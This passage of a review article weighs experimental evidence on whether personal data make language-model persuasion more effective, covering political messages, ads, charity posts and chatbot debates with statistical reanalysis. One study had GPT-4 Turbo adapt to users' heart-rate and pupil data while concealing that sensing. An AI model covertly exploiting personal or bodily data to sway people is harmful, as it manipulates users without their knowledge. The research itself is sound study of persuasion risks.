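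Argyle and colleagues say their design was well powered to detect differences of 2 points or more, and a calculation after the experiments put the smallest detectable difference at about 1.5 points. If they meant the customary 80% power, the standard error was about 0.5 to 0.7 points, and an observed difference of zero would exclude gains above roughly 1.0 to 1.4 points. This is more precise than Hackenburg and Margetts's result, even though each version had only about 310 readers per experiment. The precision is probably higher because Argyle and colleagues also measured each person's attitudes before the message.

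They argue that any gain their experiments missed would have to be smaller than theories of persuasion generally expect. That is a fair point about the theories, but it is less reassuring for someone worried about misuse. The generic message's whole effect was only around 3 points, so a missed gain of one point would make a campaign's messages about a third more persuasive.

### Checking that the versions differed

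A null result means little if the tailored and generic messages were nearly identical. Argyle and colleagues checked this with embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meaning and style get similar numbers. They converted everything GPT-4 wrote for each participant into 1,024 numbers, then reduced these to two dimensions to plot each participant's text as a point. The calculation did not use the version each text came from, but the generic and tailored messages still formed separate clusters, close to each other and far from the conversations, which indicates that the two kinds of message did differ.

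The team then asked a newer model, GPT-4o, to summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, and repeated the procedure with the summaries. This time the versions overlapped heavily, and the main division was between liberal and conservative arguments. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that no version was more persuasive just because it had better arguments.

The same finding also narrows what the experiment tested. Personalization could help by choosing a different argument for each person, or by presenting the same argument differently. If GPT-4 gave a Catholic accountant and an atheist student the same core argument in different words, the experiment mostly tested presentation. However, one-sentence summaries may hide differences in supporting points, so the overlap doesn't prove that the arguments were identical. Separate clusters could arise because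 the tailoring prompt produces a recognizable style whatever the profile contains, so they don't prove good tailoring either. Messages tailored to the wrong person would have helped to settle this, but the experiments did not include any.

### Donations to charity

The donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues are the most recent of these studies and used a later model, GPT-4.5. Before dividing the ten-cent bonus, each participant saw six posts of at most 280 characters from six cancer charities. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one matched the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one matched somebody very different.

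In the first experiment (658 people), personalized posts raised no more than generic ones (*P* = 0.688). Falsely personalized posts raised less than personalized ones (*P* = 0.013), though not significantly less than generic ones. In the second (642 people), personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1% for generic posts (*P* = 0.010) and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. Personalized posts thus raised nearly a quarter more than generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

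Caffier and colleagues attribute the change to the human writers. In the first experiment, students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote for all kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves, and the ten most effective posts each won $10. The second group plausibly knew their audience better.

But GPT-4.5's posts did not change. The team reused them from the first experiment. If better human writers were the explanation, the gain should have grown for human posts and stayed the same for the model's posts. The appendix reports *P* values and standard errors separately for the two kinds of author, and from these one can work out the approximate gain, in cents out of ten:

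| Author of the posts | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.05 (*P* = 0.89) | 0.22 (*P* = 0.15) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.07 (*P* = 0.77) | 0.27 (*P* = 0.06) |

The gain grew about as much for the model's unchanged posts as for the new human ones, so the writers cannot be the main explanation. Chance is a simpler explanation. The gain for GPT-4.5 rose by 0.20 cents, with a standard error of about 0.16 cents for that rise, so the two experiments do not really contradict each other. Combining them gives a gain of about 0.15 cents for the model's posts, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.3 cents, which is weak evidence for a small benefit from personalization.

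Even this estimate depends on only 12 generic posts, two per charity, compared with 288 personalized ones, all written by GPT-4.5. If those 12 happened to be slightly less persuasive than typical generic posts, personalization would look better than it is, and using the same posts again would repeat the error. The studies by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write a new generic message for every reader. Participants in the donation experiments also saw all six posts on one page, which invites direct comparison, unlike a social media feed.

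Personalization affected the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts differently from donations. In the second experiment, participants rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts 4.93 and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. False personalization clearly lowered the ratings and accurate personalization did not raise them, as in the first experiment. But donations in the second experiment were higher with accurately personalized posts than with generic ones, and no lower with falsely personalized posts. I would expect a real advantage to show up in both measures, so the disagreement is another reason to treat the donation gain as provisional.

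### Smaller studies and weaker baselines

Few other experiments allow a useful comparison between personalized and generic messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalization. Most researchers had tested only generic messages.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) compared personalized and generic persuasion, but in short structured debates with GPT-4o-mini rather than single messages. The model shifted opinions by an average of 0.78 points on a seven-point scale without personal data, and by 0.48 points with the person's demographics and personality scores. Only 33 people took part, each in six different exchanges. The difference is −0.30, with an interval from about −0.95 to +0.35 if the two averages are treated as independent, so personalization could have made the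 model substantially less persuasive or usefully more so. The comparison version was also not fully generic, because the model was given the person's initial opinion and a short written statement of it.

In the transcripts, Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized replies spent much of their roughly 200 words empathizing and restating the other person's view, which left less room for facts. This fits the idea that personal details can take the place of better arguments. A more elaborate version, in which several copies of the model planned each reply together, did best, at 1.15 points. But it combined personal data with invented statistics and extra planning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the personal data.

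Gains are much larger when the baseline is weaker. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), people rated messages personalized by a language model at about 3.8 out of 5 for acceptance, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for non-personalized ones. Given the smaller gains in the other experiments, personal information alone probably doesn't explain a gap of a full point, and the model's writing may account for much of it. Acceptance ratings also don't show whether people exercised more.

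Dalmiere and colleagues did not test personalization separately from a persuasive prompt. Their GPT-4 texts used both, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect. They did find that training a model on persuasive text raised attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on their measure.

### What a single message can test

With a single message, the generic version stays generic, both versions can have the same length, and every reader gets the same amount of attention. The experiment is also cheap to repeat with thousands of people. In the two strongest studies, a short list of demographic facts did not make a one-off political message much more persuasive, at least for GPT-4.

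Commercial chatbots have more information about their users than a form with ten boxes can collect. Such a form does not record that someone's father lost his job when a factory closed, or that they distrust statistics but listen to doctors. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter more than the facts they used. Months of stored conversations, which a model writing one message to a stranger lacks, could contain that information, along with evidence of which arguments have worked on that person before.

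A model that writes a single message also cannot adjust it to the reader's response. If GPT-4 wrongly predicts from a reader's age and religion that an appeal to tradition will work, it has no chance to change the argument. In a conversation, it could drop the appeal after one reply and try something else.

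## Messages matched to personality and values

The largest experiments with written messages used profiles made up mainly of demographic and political facts. Many psychologists expect personality and moral values to better predict what will persuade a person, because they describe what the person wants rather than which groups they belong to. Experiments on these traits provide the strongest case for personalization, but most measured how people rated messages rather than whether they changed their minds.

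### Seven tests with early versions of ChatGPT

Matz and colleagues ran four studies, made up of seven sub-studies, with 1,788 people in total. They used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Most of the messages targeted one of the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Others targeted regulatory focus, which is whether someone cares more about achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. Some targeted the concerns identified by moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The prompts were very short. The one for an iPhone advertisement aimed at extraverts contained little more than the product and the words "extraverted and enthusiastic".

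In the table, matching "helped" if the effect was statistically significant.

| Sub-study | People | Messages compared | What people did | Did matching help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads for the high and low ends of each trait, side by side | Judged which ad was more effective | Yes for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion; no for agreeableness |
| 1b | 471 | The same pairs; some people knew that an AI had written or tailored them | The same | Yes for the same three traits, whatever people knew |
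| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads for opposite ends of a trait; exercise messages for opposite regulatory focus; climate speeches for five moral foundations | Compared the ads and exercise messages in pairs; divided 100 points among the speeches | Sneakers: openness and extraversion only. Exercise: no. Speeches: loyalty, fairness, authority and political ideology, but not care or purity |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads for the high ends of four traits, one at a time | Rated each ad and said what they would pay | Ratings: openness and extraversion. Price: extraversion only |
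| 3b | 196 | Liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning climate speeches, one at a time | Rated each speech and said what they would donate | Yes for both |
| 3c | 320 | One of two opposite iPhone ads, then one of two climate speeches | Rated them and named a price or donation | Ratings: yes for both topics. Money: no for both |
| 4 | 297 | A personalized and a generic ad for a trip to Rome, and the same for sneakers | Rated each ad and said what they would pay | Rome: yes for ratings and price. Sneakers: no for both |

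The effects were modest but fairly consistent. In sub-study 1b, the largest, people one standard deviation more extraverted had a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverts' advertisement. The figure for openness was 0.16. Of the 33 effects Matz and colleagues tested, 30 were in the predicted direction and about 60% were significant. The effects are not independent, because many involve the same people or advertisements, but chance alone would not produce such a pattern.

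Only four of these 33 effects, all in sub-study 4, compare a personalized message with a generic one. The others compare messages written for different kinds of people, so they also include any harm done by a mismatched message. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer sub-study 4 as evidence that matching itself has a benefit.

### The comparison with generic advertisements

Participants in sub-study 4 had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. The researchers picked the trait on which each participant was furthest from average and had GPT-3.5 write an advertisement aimed at someone with, for example, low conscientiousness. They had first tried giving the model the whole profile, but it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message.

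Each person saw both versions of the advertisement for each product, in random order. In responses to the first advertisement they saw, people rated the Rome trip 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and would pay $117 more for it if the advertisement was personalized. Including both of each person's answers reduced the differences to 0.24 points and $58. The smaller figures are probably more accurate, because comparing people with themselves removes chance differences between the groups, such as differences in income. They could be slightly too low if people tended to repeat their first answer.

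On a 0 to 100 scale, ratings rise by about 4 points for the Rome holiday (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7) and about 2 points for the sneakers (−1 to 4). Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday is easier to personalize than a shoe because an advertisement can emphasize different activities for different people.

These figures probably overstate the gain over a strong generic message. The generic prompt was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", with no request to be persuasive, and the team used only five generic advertisements per product. Telling a model to write for a particular kind of reader may also produce a more vivid and specific advertisement that everyone prefers. Sub-study 4 did not test this, which would have required showing people advertisements written for somebody else's personality.

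When Caffier and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt the same, GPT-4.5's generic and personalized charity posts got almost identical ratings. Readers' likes and dislikes were also similar. In the second experiment, they averaged 0.65 for generic posts and 0.68 for personalized ones on a scale from −1 to 1 (*P* = 0.69). The personalized posts used demographics, politics and religiosity rather than personality, so these findings do not contradict the result for Rome. They suggest, however, that a better generic prompt can narrow the gap between generic and personalized messages.

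### Political advertisements matched to openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), tested whether matching also works for political advertising, and whether software could fully automate it. They began with 1,552 political advertisements that appeared on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. An existing language model, trained to predict what sort of person would read a text, gave each advertisement an openness score. The team chose ten and showed all of them to 440 people in one study and about 800 in another. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale, then answered 12 questions that measured their openness.

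The measure of mismatch was the distance between the person's openness and the advertisement's score:

$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = |z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)|$$

*i* is the person, *j* is the advertisement, and *z* marks a score measured in standard deviations from the average. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second, or about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

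Next, the team gave GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 a definition of openness and had them rephrase each advertisement twice, once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. The team used the scoring model to check whether the two versions differed as intended, and had human raters check a smaller sample. By the model's scores, the average difference was only 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3, but 0.51 for GPT-3.5. The team then took the ten pairs from each model with the largest difference between versions and showed about 800 people a randomly chosen version from each pair. The effect of mismatch was −0.01 for GPT-3 (*P* = 0.057) and −0.03 for GPT-3.5 (*P* < 0.001).

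The effect for GPT-3.5 is less than half the effect for the original advertisements, perhaps because the originals also differed in topic. People high in openness lean left on average, so some of the larger effect may come from people preferring politics they agree with. Rewriting a single advertisement in two ways removes most of that problem. But the ten pairs were the most distinct that each model produced, so a campaign that used all of a model's output would probably see an even smaller effect.

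Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when messages reach many people. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuades another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the middle of the scale, which is a much smaller change than switching their vote.

In a follow-up, Carrella and colleagues tested whether warnings would help people resist matched advertisements. Across three studies, they recruited 1,767 people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness and showed each person ten matched advertisements and five "non-targeted" ones. Participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. However, the non-targeted advertisements were mismatched rather than generic. Leaving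 out the middle 40% of people also makes the average effect of matching look larger than it would be across the whole population.

### When one version suits everyone

Even when a trait predicts how much people like a message, targeting gains nothing if the same message is best for everybody. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages for people high or low in a trait and asked 618 Chinese participants, nearly all graduates, to compare them. In the last of their three studies, the whole sample's average preference for the extraverted message about a music festival was at least 0.65 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint. High and low scorers differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations on any topic in that study, so the less extraverted half can have been at most about 0.34 below the average. They must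 also have preferred the extraverted message, so choosing messages by personality would have gained nothing. For bottled water, neither version was more popular overall, and different people favoured different versions. Matching could be useful there, though the experiment had no generic message to compare it with.

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that tailoring can fail because it crowds out the best arguments. In their first study, the prompt didn't specify which points GPT-4 should make about a smartwatch or a flu vaccination, and matching worked for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. The smartwatch message for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions, while the one for less open people described health data, calls and payments. In the second study, the prompt specified the main functions or benefits that every version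 had to mention, and matching worked in nearly all cases. The two studies had different participants, so this was not a randomized comparison.

A similar problem affects the first experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Each of 400 Americans rated a one-line phone advertisement, written by a human or by GPT-3.5 to appeal to either openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness advertisement at 4.14 out of 5, while other people gave it 3.71 (*P* = 0.02). They also reported stronger intentions to buy the phone and to find out more about it. For neuroticism, people with the matching trait gave slightly lower ratings than others, but the difference was not significant.

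This design compares different people's reactions to the same message, rather than the effects of two messages, so it can't rule out that open people are just keener on new phones. When participants later saw all four advertisements together, 58% chose one of the two written for openness, so that appeal was more popular in general. In a second experiment, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personalization and used newer models, including GPT-5, to make advertisements based on general principles such as authority and popularity. People preferred these to human-made advertisements 59% of the time. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the second shows that models can now make strong advertisements without personalizing them.

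### Rating a message and changing one's mind

Most of these experiments asked people how persuasive they found a message or what they thought they would do. Ratings are easy to collect and sensitive to small differences between messages. Simchon and colleagues justify relying on them by citing a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes.

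*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such a correlation cannot show which of two messages works better. Suppose message A gets an average rating of 5 out of 7 and moves opinion by 2 points, while message B gets a rating of 4 and moves opinion by 4 points. Among the readers of each message, those who rate it higher may also change their minds more. The correlation between ratings and attitude change is then positive for both messages, but anyone who chooses by average rating will pick A, the less effective message.

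Carrella and colleagues reply that in later experiments, higher-rated vaping prevention advertisements did more to reduce people's susceptibility to vaping over time. They add that their own scale includes attitudes and intentions, such as whether people would click the link. This is reasonable evidence that ratings can identify better messages in some settings.

Personalized messages are harder to evaluate because tailoring can raise ratings directly. A message that reflects a person's values is pleasant to read and may seem convincing because the person already agrees with much of it, which leaves little room to change their mind. Asking how much people would spend or donate is a somewhat stricter test than asking for ratings, even when the money is hypothetical. In sub-study 3c, where each person saw only one of the two opposing messages, Matz and colleagues found that matching raised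 ratings but had no significant effect on how much people would spend or donate. The estimates for money were small and positive, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

### Adapting to hidden bodily signals

The virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues measured changes of opinion. Each of 24 participants had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen to defend. The headset's sensors were the same throughout, but the model received their data in only two of the four conversations. The data showed how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, and the model was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The team told participants about the sensing after the second conversation.

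Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Afterwards the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The adaptive chatbot also moved opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale (95% CI 0.06 to 1.07), and this advantage did not differ significantly before and after the announcement. Learning about the sensing may therefore have changed how people judged the chatbot more than how far it moved their opinions. But the announcement always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the later ratings. The sample of 24 people is also too small to show that the effect on attitudes stayed the same.

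It is also unclear whether the bodily signals themselves helped, because the ordinary chatbot had neither the data nor the instructions to adapt. The two chatbots also argued differently, with question marks in an average of 92% of the ordinary one's replies and 68% of the adaptive one's. Conversations with the adaptive chatbot were slightly shorter. The ordinary chatbot was a weak baseline because it kept asking questions and was rated 2.33 out of 7. Telling it to be more assertive might have produced much of the gain. Giving the adaptive chatbot another person's heart rate and pupil data would show whether the real signals mattered.

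### The exchange over the null result

In a 2024 letter to the journal *PNAS*, Teeny and Matz blamed Hackenburg and Margetts's null result on limited demographic data and weak tailoring. They argued in the letter's title that researchers should study "when", not "if", AI can improve personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that they had claimed only that current models were not "guaranteed" to benefit from personalization, not that it could not work. They defended demographic data as relevant to political attitudes and available to campaigns. They also pointed out that several of the studies with positive results, including those by Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues, had not measured attitude change.

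Later evidence gives only limited support to the claim that the data were too thin. Matz and colleagues got their best result by giving the model a single trait, which is less information than GPT-4 had for most of Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages. The British project gave models people's own opinions and reasons, and its overall estimate for personalization was under half a point. Defenders of psychological targeting can still argue that the kind of information matters more than the amount. That claim remains open because no large experiment on attitude change has yet compared messages matched to personality or moral values with a strong generic message.

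The complaint about weak tailoring has held up better. The smartwatch messages show that a model can write clearly different versions for different personalities and still tailor them badly, and that a better prompt can help. This evidence supports Teeny and Matz's view that the result depends on how the model personalizes, but it does not show that better tailoring would persuade people more than a good generic message.

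Hackenburg and Margetts's defence of demographics is only partly convincing. A trait can predict a person's opinion very well without predicting which argument will change it. In the experiments on presidential advertising, for example, Democrats and Republicans held very different views of the candidates but responded to the ads to a similar degree. Their point about what campaigns know is stronger, but it may not last. Software can already estimate personality from what people read or write, and chatbots store past conversations. Such estimates will contain errors, which can quickly cancel out a small gain from targeting.

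Hackenburg and Margetts are right about outcomes, and newer studies of personality matching have not solved the problem. Xu and colleagues asked people which message made them feel more positive about the topic, which is still a person's own judgement of the message's effect. Meguellati and colleagues measured intentions.

### A framework for comparing studies

In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) propose a framework for working out when personalization succeeds. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes its four categories. The first is how the persuader gets information about the person, such as through surveys, online activity or conversations with a chatbot. The second is the type of information, such as demographics, behaviour or psychological traits. The third is the strategy for using that information,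 including whether to address one trait or several. The fourth is delivery, which covers the medium, whether the message is interactive and whether the person receives it more than once.

Most studies have targeted one trait at a time, and few have examined repeated messages. In one that did, *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), ninety people evaluated sets of messages about changing their behaviour, some of which a model had adapted to Big Five traits. Their evaluations were more strongly associated with how many adapted messages they had seen than with differences between individual messages. If this preliminary result holds up, experiments with a single message could miss a benefit that builds up over time. But the sample was small, and the study measured perceptions rather than behaviour.

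The framework's four categories all concern how the persuader makes and delivers the personalized message. The choice of comparison message and outcome can matter just as much. Sub-study 4 by Matz and colleagues and the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts both took information from questionnaires and delivered a short text once. Within the framework, they differ mainly in the type and number of traits. But Matz and colleagues compared ratings of personalized holiday and shoe advertisements with ratings of a minimally prompted alternative, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured political attitudes and asked the model to be persuasive in both the personalized and comparison versions. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

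Teeny expects AI to be particularly good at delivering messages interactively. He told Kellogg Insight that even in one-on-one conversation, people find it hard to adjust their arguments as they talk. A chatbot can change its tone or argument after every reply and prompt the person to reveal information that would help it persuade them.

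## Experiments with live conversations

Researchers can test whether personal data make a model more persuasive in conversation by providing the data in a randomly chosen share of conversations. The best-known experiment of this kind used short debates with GPT-4, and the British project on political opinions is by far the largest. Two smaller experiments from 2026 used a newer model and reached opposite results.

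### Debates with GPT-4

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific. Each reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software matched each waiting participant with an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. It gave each pair one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and told participants which side to argue, regardless of their own opinion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a ten-minute debate, in which they wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

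In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's answers to the form. When GPT-4 had these answers, it was instructed to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. With or without them, it was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so human debaters wrote more.

For the analysis, the team reversed the scale where necessary, so that 5 always meant full agreement with the opponent's side. Writing $\tilde{A}$ for this adjusted answer after the debate, the outcome is the odds that it lies above a given point $a$ on the scale:

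$$\text{odds}(a) = \frac{P(\tilde{A} > a)}{P(\tilde{A} \le a)}, \qquad a = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

A partial proportional odds model estimates how much each kind of opponent raises or lowers these odds, given how much people agreed beforehand. It suits answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", which are ordered but have no fixed distance between them.

| Opponent | Had personal data? | People analysed | Change in odds of greater agreement (95% CI) |
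|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 300 | Reference group |
| Human | Yes | 150 | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 | No | 150 | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 150 | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

Every percentage in the table is relative to human opponents without personal data. Dividing the two GPT-4 odds ratios (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49) compares GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The result matches the corrected estimate of 48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The original article concluded that GPT-4 with the data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. The corrected figures do not support that wording, although the best estimate is still a sizeable gain.

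Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of debates, leaving out ties. This figure restates the same odds ratio, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 with the data against GPT-4 without it is about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Some later work misstates what both numbers mean. In the introduction to their October 2026 paper, Dalmiere and colleagues call the 64.4% a "success rate" and write that "personalization increases persuasion odds by 81.2%" compared with a human persuader who has no personal data. They name the right comparison group but credit the whole difference to personalization. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, about a third of the difference comes from replacing the human with GPT-4 and two thirds from adding the data, and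 neither part is statistically significant by itself. Wei and colleagues summarize the result more accurately, writing that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents.

With 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit from personalization. Based on the corrected interval, the true odds ratio would have to be about 1.84 for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is roughly a third of a standard deviation, or 8 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

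The debate format also makes the results harder to apply to ordinary conversations. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Writing arguments for a position can strengthen belief in it, so GPT-4 may have partly offset this self-persuasion. Personal data did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive, but they had only a few minutes to work out how to use it.

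It is also unclear how the data would have helped. GPT-4's writing had much the same style with and without the data, according to measures such as analytical language, emotional tone and ease of reading. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data. This is plausible, because a debater with one or two sentences per stage has to leave out most possible arguments, and knowing about the opponent could help it choose which to use.

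### Three ways of using personal data

The British project had far more statistical power. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants in the UK, on 707 political issues. Before talking to one of 19 models, participants rated how much they agreed with a position, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random.

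The project tried three methods of personalization:

| Method | Data | How the system used the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The person's initial rating and written reasons | The prompt included them |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue | The model trained on successful conversations, about half of which came with such data |
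| Reward model | The same as for fine-tuning | The reward model used them to predict which draft reply would persuade the person most |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so it could in principle detect which arguments work on which people. But the estimated gain from personalization was similar across methods and experiments and never exceeded one point. The pooled estimate was 0.43 points, compared with an effect of 8.5 points for conversations without personalization, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript. Personal data therefore made the models about 5% more persuasive.

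To pool the results, the team first left out the people who had no persuasive conversation. They then ran a separate regression for each combination of experiment, type of model and training method, comparing people whose conversations were personalized with people whose conversations were not. Each regression adjusted for the person's initial opinion. The overall figure is a precision-weighted average, in which each estimate $g_k$ counts in inverse proportion to its squared standard error:

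$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_k g_k / \text{SE}_k^2}{\sum_k 1 / \text{SE}_k^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k 1/\text{SE}_k^2}}$$

Suppose one experiment estimates a gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.4, and another estimates 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The second gets four times the weight in the average, which is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.18, smaller than that of either experiment.

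The interval from 0.22 to 0.64 leaves little doubt that the average gain over this mix of models and methods was above zero and well below one point. It does not cover the uncertainty about how much a new method would gain, or about the average gain if the best existing method were used more often. No method had an estimated gain of more than one point, but the true gain for a method with few conversations could be somewhat higher than its estimate.

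Randomization also changed the result in another project. Yazan and colleagues describe the sequence of experiments in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. In the first three, chatbots tailored their answers to every participant's political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as their most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and found no significant difference between that group and the one with personalization.

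### Personal data compared with information

Several other changes to the British chatbots had larger effects than personal data. The comparisons below are in percentage points.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | +0.63 (*P* = 0.003) |
| Ten times more training compute | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
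| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-source models | +2.32 (*P* < 0.001) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 (*P* < 0.001) |

For comparison, the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The information prompt, which was only a few lines long, raised the effect by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

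The figure for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) comes mostly from open-source models that the team had adapted for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, ten times more compute added an estimated 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it is uncertain whether a larger model or personal data would add more to the persuasiveness of commercial chatbots.

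Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' persuasiveness to the number of factual claims they made. Across the eight strategies, they estimate that each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the models' total gain from personal data equals the gain associated with about one and a half extra claims. The strategies that paid most attention to the listener did badly. Deep canvassing, which draws out people's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, were less persuasive than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

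The June 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders tested the role of quantity and speed more directly. When Hackenburg and colleagues left the AI unrestricted, it replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Holding the AI to roughly human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% CI 2.8 to 5.5). Its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). People's ratings of its argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7.

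That loss is ten times the British estimate for personal data. The restriction changed length, delay and number of claims together, so the experiment does not show how much each mattered. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, so having fewer claims is the most likely reason for the loss. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

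One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make the one that suits the listener best. If so, a chatbot that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which argument will work on a particular person. A profile of that person would then add very little, even if people differ a great deal in which arguments move them.

Conversation itself also added far more than personal data did. Petrova (2026) wrote in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that neither customized messages nor deep conversations seem to beat a single basic argument, as Argyle and colleagues had found. The British project's results support the claim about customized messages but not the one about conversations. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions 6.9 points, and conversations with the same model moved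 them 3.60 points further. A model can make many more claims when it talks for several minutes, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the British project leaves untested

The comparison between personalized and generic conversations was fair because both the version each participant got and the strategy the model followed were randomly assigned. But the result for generic conversations was an average over eight strategies, some of them weak. A safety tester would want to know how much personalization adds when both versions use the best strategy, which could be more or less than 0.43 points.

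Having participants write down their reasons beforehand may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Even the people whose chatbot never saw the text had just put their opinion into words. They could easily repeat it in their first reply, which would give the generic model most of what the personalized prompt contained. Someone who opens a chatbot without having thought about the issue might reveal less.

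A more basic limitation was that the reward model could only choose among drafts, and the team notes that commercial models may write drafts that closely resemble each other. All the drafts at a given turn also followed the same strategy, so the system could not use someone's profile to decide between, say, telling a story and giving statistics. Personal data might help most in choosing a whole approach for each person, which would be closer to what Tappin and colleagues did when they matched people with different advertisements.

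None of the three methods used personality scores, moral values or records of earlier conversations like those Akbulut and colleagues gave to one of their chatbots. The newest models tested were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. A better model might infer more from the same data, or it might argue well enough to need the data less.

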